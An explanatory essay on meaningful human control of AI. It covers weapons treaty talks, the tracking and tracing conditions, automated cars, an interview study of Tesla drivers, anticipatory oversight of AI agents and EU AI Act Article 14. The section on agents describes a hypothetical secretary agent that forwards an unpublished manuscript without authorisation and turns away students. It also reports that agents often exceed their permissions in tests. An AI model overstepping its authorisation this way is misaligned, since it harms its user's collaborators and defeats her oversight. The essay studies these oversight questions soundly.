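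Article 36 (2024) describes weapons that attack whatever their sensors match to a general target profile. The user doesn't choose the particular target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. Article 36 wants the definition of autonomous weapons to include those that need only nominal human input after activation, so that nobody can avoid the rules by adding a button.

Suppose an operator has to approve every strike. Her screen shows "vehicle, 94% match", and she has eight seconds to decide. She would refuse if she knew the vehicle was an ambulance, but she can't find out, so she approves strikes on ambulances and tanks alike. Although every strike needs her approval, her objection to hitting ambulances has no effect on what the weapon hits. An airbag, by contrast, does what the driver wants without anyone activating it.

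### Where the weapons talks stand

Countries have discussed meaningful human control since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The CCW expert group's draft *Rolling Text* of December 2025 refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Australia, Brazil, Germany, the UK and others supported this term, while Austria and Belgium would have preferred the word "meaningful". The United States rejected "human control" altogether and, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead in March 2026. It argued that existing law doesn't require a fixed standard of control and that such a standard could restrict legitimate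 military uses.

The expert group adopted its final report in September. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a press report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats cut a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Human Rights Watch still considered the remaining text a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

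Most countries wanted to start those negotiations at a conference in November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that by the last morning the text said "elaborate" instead. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the talks ended with an agreement to hold two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules. The rules that countries eventually propose could be optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

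### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have been more precise than diplomats about what control requires. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. They adapted these from a theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for what they do when it comes from a mechanism of their own that responds to reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain the conditions roughly like this:

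- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so it would act differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands it well enough, both technically and morally, to answer for what it does.

A thermometer tracks temperature but not humidity, because its mercury rises and falls with the temperature and doesn't move when only the humidity changes. Similarly, the strikes the operator approves don't track whether a vehicle is an ambulance.

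Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply the conditions to a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. Its manufacturer advertises this, but also requires the driver to stay alert and take over when the car sounds an alarm. The car doesn't monitor whether she is alert. Suppose she is on her way home, would rather be late than take risks, and passes a school where the speed limit is 50 km/h. To test tracking, change one reason at a time and see whether the car does anything different:

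| Reason | If it holds | If it doesn't | Does the car track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A child is in the road** | Brakes | Drives on | Yes |
| **Children are just leaving school** | Passes at 50 km/h | Passes at 50 km/h | No |
| **The driver cares more about safety than speed** | Passes at 50 km/h | Passes at 50 km/h | No |

Jiang and colleagues' robot experiments, which changed the instruction but not the scene, were in effect tests of tracking too.

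The child in the road is a proximal reason, meaning one that is narrow and close in time to the action. The driver's plan to get home safely is a distal reason. Distal reasons are broader and further removed from any one action, and they include plans, values, and the duties of a role. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio drew this distinction, and Baum and colleagues repeat their point that a car can respond perfectly to proximal reasons and still fail to respond to distal ones.

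Ignoring a distal reason can decide what happens even when the car brakes correctly. If the car takes t seconds to react, its stopping distance is

v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed and a is how hard it brakes. With a reaction time of half a second and firm braking of 7 m/s², it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 9 metres from 30 km/h. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the car will hit the child at the higher speed, however well it brakes. At the speed the driver would have chosen, it will stop in time.

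Under the tracing condition, someone must be able to answer for this. The driver knows about the school, but she has seen the advertisements and doesn't know that the car ignores school hours. The engineers know how the software sets its speed, but perhaps none of them considered this situation. If nobody had both kinds of understanding, the condition fails and there is a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can properly be held responsible. The person who can answer for the harm doesn't have to be in the car, and could be an engineer who had studied streets near schools and approved the speed rule.

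The two conditions are independent. A car might match its driver's plans by luck, without anyone understanding why, and engineers might completely understand a car that doesn't respond to anyone's reasons.

### Designing the car for control

Tracking and tracing don't tell an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore propose four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. This is how they could apply to the car:

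| Property | The car as sold | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| **An explicit moral domain:** designers specify where the system ought to operate as well as where it can | The engineers listed the roads and weather it can handle | It slows to 30 km/h when children are arriving at or leaving school |
| **Compatible representations:** the person and the AI have suitable pictures of each other and the situation | She thinks it drives itself, and it assumes she is watching | It checks her attention and shows her what it has detected |
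| **Responsibility that matches ability and authority** | She is responsible for everything, including emergencies that give her no time | The manufacturer answers for those emergencies |
| **Links between the AI's actions and people who know they are responsible** | Nobody in particular decided how fast it should pass a school | A named engineer approves the rule, and the car records when it uses it |

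The moral domain extends the operational design domain, which car engineers already use to specify the road types, weather and traffic in which a car can drive itself. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. The operational design domain doesn't cover how a system ought to be used. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hammer, which a person can use as a weapon but ought to use on nails.

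The third property is the hardest for this car to meet. At 50 km/h, the car covers more than 35 metres in the 2.7 seconds that an average driver needs to take over. If a child is 15 metres away, the driver could not prevent the crash even if she were made responsible for it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrate them with hypothetical cases, so the properties are more useful as a checklist than as evidence that a system is safe. A designer also can't list every morally important situation in advance. Someone who readily thinks of the school might still miss a funeral procession or a street party.

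### What Tesla drivers reported

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for tracking and tracing in 99 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta. They left out four other interviews, which were in German. The interviewers asked drivers how they used the systems and when they felt safe or unsafe, without introducing the idea of meaningful human control.

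To assess tracking, Suryana and colleagues examined comments about four safety features. They checked whether each feature had behaved as Tesla says it should, and whether the driver had felt safe and trusted it. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both criteria in more than 80% of the relevant comments. Emergency braking and collision warnings were much less consistent. One driver said the car had braked for a vehicle he hadn't noticed, but others said their car had braked for nothing, or would have driven over a piece of wood if they hadn't taken over.

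Drivers never felt positive about a feature that didn't work as Tesla described, but they sometimes felt unsafe even when a feature did. One car stayed in its lane but passed uncomfortably close to parked vehicles. Another braked for a turning car about 200 metres away. A manufacturer that tests only whether its features meet their specifications would miss these problems.

The study assessed tracing by whether drivers stayed alert, kept their hands on the wheel, were ready to act and accepted responsibility. Drivers followed these rules inconsistently, and their answers depended on their confidence and the system they were using. One person said of lane keeping, "I trust that it's keeping me in the lane", and admitted paying less attention to it. Lane keeping was one of the two features that best matched what drivers wanted, so good tracking may weaken tracing by giving drivers less reason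 to watch.

A weakness of the study is that it holds the driver responsible for the car because Tesla's terms do, and then measures how well she follows Tesla's instructions. A driver could keep both hands on the wheel without understanding when the cameras fail. Tracing requires that understanding, which an engineer might have instead.

Suryana and colleagues recruited most of the drivers through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts and counted comments rather than events, so the percentages don't measure how often the features work. The features also mostly concern proximal reasons, such as a car in the blind spot, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether the cars served drivers' broader plans. Drivers' feelings are also an imperfect guide to control. An earlier analysis, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that drivers usually felt safer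 when the car tracked their reasons, but with notable exceptions.

### Setting the terms before an agent acts

Distal reasons are even easier to lose with an AI agent, because it takes so many small steps. In September 2026 Baum and colleagues proposed "anticipatory oversight", in which a person decides, before the agent acts, what rules it must follow and when it must ask her. Their example is an agent that works as a secretary for the head of a research group.

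The agent declines a meeting when the time is taken or the topic seems unimportant. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students, even though its user considers mentoring a central part of her job. It also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each of whom has a plausible reason to see it. Each action looks reasonable by itself, so checking them individually wouldn't reveal the problem.

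Baum and colleagues would have her write what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. Hers might include:

- **Purposes:** answer routine messages and arrange meetings, putting students ahead of journalists.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** never send an unpublished manuscript outside the group.
- **Considerations:** where no rule settles a case, give weight to mentoring and confidentiality.
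- **Escalation triggers:** ask her before declining a second student in the same week.

She then lets the agent work, looks for patterns in what it did, revises the agenda and repeats the process. She doesn't have to know everything she wants at the start, because she can learn from the pattern of refusals that she cares about something she never wrote down. But by the time she finds out, the agent has already turned some students away.

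The process can fail in four ways, and Baum and colleagues use these to work out who should answer for the result:

| Failure | What it could look like | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | Her agenda doesn't mention students | She does |
| **Translation** | She writes "protect mentoring", but the software can only store a list of banned actions | The provider |
| **Compliance** | The software stores her rule correctly, but the agent breaks it | The provider |
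| **Inspection** | She never reads the records, or nobody could make sense of them | She does if she was careless, the provider if the records are unusable |

Harm can happen even when nothing fails. Suppose she writes a sensible agenda and checks the records carefully, but the manuscript leaks through an interaction that nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues argue that she still owes her collaborator an explanation. They call this obligation strict moral answerability, and it doesn't depend on fault. She is open to blame, however, only if she can show neither that her agenda was right nor that she couldn't reasonably have known about the gap in it.

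The philosopher David Shoemaker would disagree, because he thinks a person can answer for a harm only if she had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that she had this opportunity earlier, when she chose her precautions. Their reply seems right for someone who deploys an agent knowing roughly what could go wrong. It is less convincing when she couldn't have foreseen the type of harm, since she then couldn't have taken precautions against it.

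They also reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to divide up, so the researcher and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same leak. They think this replaces the responsibility gap with an abundance of responsibility, which is easier to manage. But it closes only part of the gap, because the collaborator gets an explanation but the account doesn't settle who has to compensate her.

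Baum and colleagues' proposal is a philosophical argument that they didn't test on anyone. The evidence on its practical side is discouraging, since writing rules in advance didn't reduce overreach in Yan's experiment and agents often exceed their permission in tests. Baum and colleagues accept that current agents don't seem to meet their requirements. They conclude that if high-risk work needs this kind of oversight, people should put off using agents for it until the agents meet those requirements.

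### Is the idea too vague, and does it blame the wrong people?

Critics, including the US government, object that meaningful human control is too vague to apply. *Human-controllable AI* also states that the term has no universally accepted definition and can't yet serve directly as a legal rule. Human Rights Watch replies in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that describing what control involves matters more than the term. Article 36 (2025) lists elements of such a description, including informed moral and legal judgements and weapons whose behaviour is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

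Engineers can test for some of these, for example by measuring how often a weapon does what its operator expects. The reported cut in September is therefore more serious than a change of terminology, because it removed some of the wording that would have made the idea less vague.

In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) translates human reasons into a form that software can read. A layer added to the car's existing controls then uses these reasons to evaluate the paths the car might take. This shows that designers can make tracking precise for a particular machine, though they still have to decide which reasons to include.

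The two conditions leave open whose reasons count. The driver wants to get home, parents want cars to pass the school slowly, and the manufacturer wants to meet its legal duties. Suryana and colleagues considered only drivers and manufacturers, so a car could have done well in their study even if it frightened pedestrians.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons, which actually count for or against an action, rather than whatever motivates its user. If a drunk driver wants to race, the car shouldn't go along with it. But Veluwenkamp also argues that tracking such reasons doesn't show who is responsible for the car, because a reason like a child's safety is a reason for everyone to slow down.

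Baum and colleagues answer that general reasons apply to a particular person through her roles. Confidentiality may matter to everyone, but it binds the researcher in particular because she works at an institution that requires it. This answer works fairly well for one person with a clear job, which is the only case they claim to cover. It doesn't help with the care robot, where the mother, her son and her doctor have different roles and want different things.

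The most serious objection is that keeping a person "in control" can expose her to blame without giving her real power over the system. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone, because she can absorb the blame and protect the company that built the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. Suryana and colleagues cite studies in which people held drivers disproportionately responsible for crashes, even when the car's limitations gave the drivers little chance to respond.

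Defenders of meaningful control reply that this misuses the idea. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property rules it out, and Baum and colleagues separate owing an explanation from deserving blame. This is a good philosophical reply, but in practice a court or an employer may not separate the two, and a company that has its customers agree to be responsible for the machine at all times has an interest in blurring the distinction.

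Making people feel more responsible is also difficult. Suryana argues that a driver will keep feeling responsible only if she constantly sees the situation as potentially dangerous. If so, a manufacturer can't sell her a relaxing trip and also rely on her for safety.

### Article 14 and the Manchester Compact

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, and avoid relying on it automatically. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the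 system must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers much of what tracing requires and gives the overseer some real power, but it does less for tracking. For example, a recruiter may use software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. She may understand the software, be free to overrule it and know how to stop it. Yet each ranking can look defensible while the software slowly filters out the career changers her company is trying to hire. Article 14 gives her the means to notice this, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the software what the company is trying to do.

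Baum and colleagues think their method is compatible with Article 14 and could help organisations comply with it. They leave open whether an agent that fails their requirements would break the law, since that depends on the case. The Article applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably wouldn't cover the secretary agent or a robot that clears tables.

The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Companies will therefore be deploying agents for at least another year before the main European rule on human oversight applies.

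*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's broader call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

The compact could reach countries that the AI Act doesn't, and disclosing incidents would help outsiders learn whether anyone had real control when something went wrong. But it is still only a proposal and lacks Article 14's detail about what an overseer must be able to do. The G20 also works by consensus and includes both the United States and Russia, so its members could weaken the wording, as happened in the weapons talks.
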